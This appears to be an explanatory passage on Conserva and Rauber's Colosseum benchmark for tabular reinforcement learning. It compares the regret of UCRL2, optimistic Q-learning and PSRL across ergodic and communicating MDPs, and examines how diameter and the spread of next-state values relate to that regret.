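Conserva and Rauber's benchmark, Colosseum, has twenty MDPs in each of four settings, chosen to vary in diameter and in the standard deviation of next-state values. They come from standard families such as RiverSwim, Taxi and several grid worlds, and from DeepSea, a family known for hard exploration. Two settings have episodes and two have one unbroken run. Each pair includes one setting with ergodic MDPs, in which every policy keeps visiting all states, and one with communicating MDPs, in which the only guarantee is that the agent can travel between any two states.

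Each agent ran with 20 random seeds, with 500,000 steps and ten minutes of training time per run. The agents were UCRL2, two optimistic versions of Q-learning, and posterior sampling (PSRL), which draws a random MDP from its current posterior distribution and plays the best policy for it. The table gives the average regret per step, rescaled to make MDPs comparable. The results for single MDPs run from 0 to 1.

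| Setting | Q-learning | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes, ergodic | 0.81 | 0.30 | – |
| Episodes, communicating | 0.83 | 0.35 | – |
| Unbroken run, ergodic | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Unbroken run, communicating | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

Regret varied widely between the MDPs in these averages. On RiverSwim without resets, UCRL2 and PSRL both had a regret of at most 0.02. On three versions of DeepSea, also without resets, no agent got below 0.78 in half a million steps. Regret also varied widely within a family. Among the three communicating versions of SimpleGrid, UCRL2 had a regret of 0.01 on two and 0.70 on the third.

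UCRL2 did far better on many of these MDPs than its regret guarantee, which gives no useful bound in the first section's example until billions of steps have passed. Tuning may be part of the reason, because Conserva and Rauber first chose each agent's settings by random search to minimise average regret on randomly generated MDPs.

Computing time also affected the results, although the lower bounds don't account for it. In unbroken runs, PSRL often used up its ten minutes before completing a quarter of the steps, then continued with the best policy it had found. Its high regret in those runs therefore reflects limited planning time as well as exploration.

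Conserva and Rauber also tested whether the theory's quantities predict regret. In a small episodic grid world, they varied one feature at a time and compared each quantity with the regret of a near-optimal agent tuned separately for every MDP. When the environment replaced more of the agent's actions with random ones, the diameter rose much faster than the regret. Reaching a chosen state became harder, but the agent's choices also mattered less, which made good policies easier to estimate. When the grid grew, the regret rose faster than the diameter. The standard deviation of next-state values fell as the randomness increased and rose only slowly with the number of states.

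For UCRL2 on the ergodic MDPs without resets, higher regret was associated with both a larger diameter and a larger standard deviation. PSRL and Q-learning appeared to be hurt more by a large standard deviation than by a large diameter.
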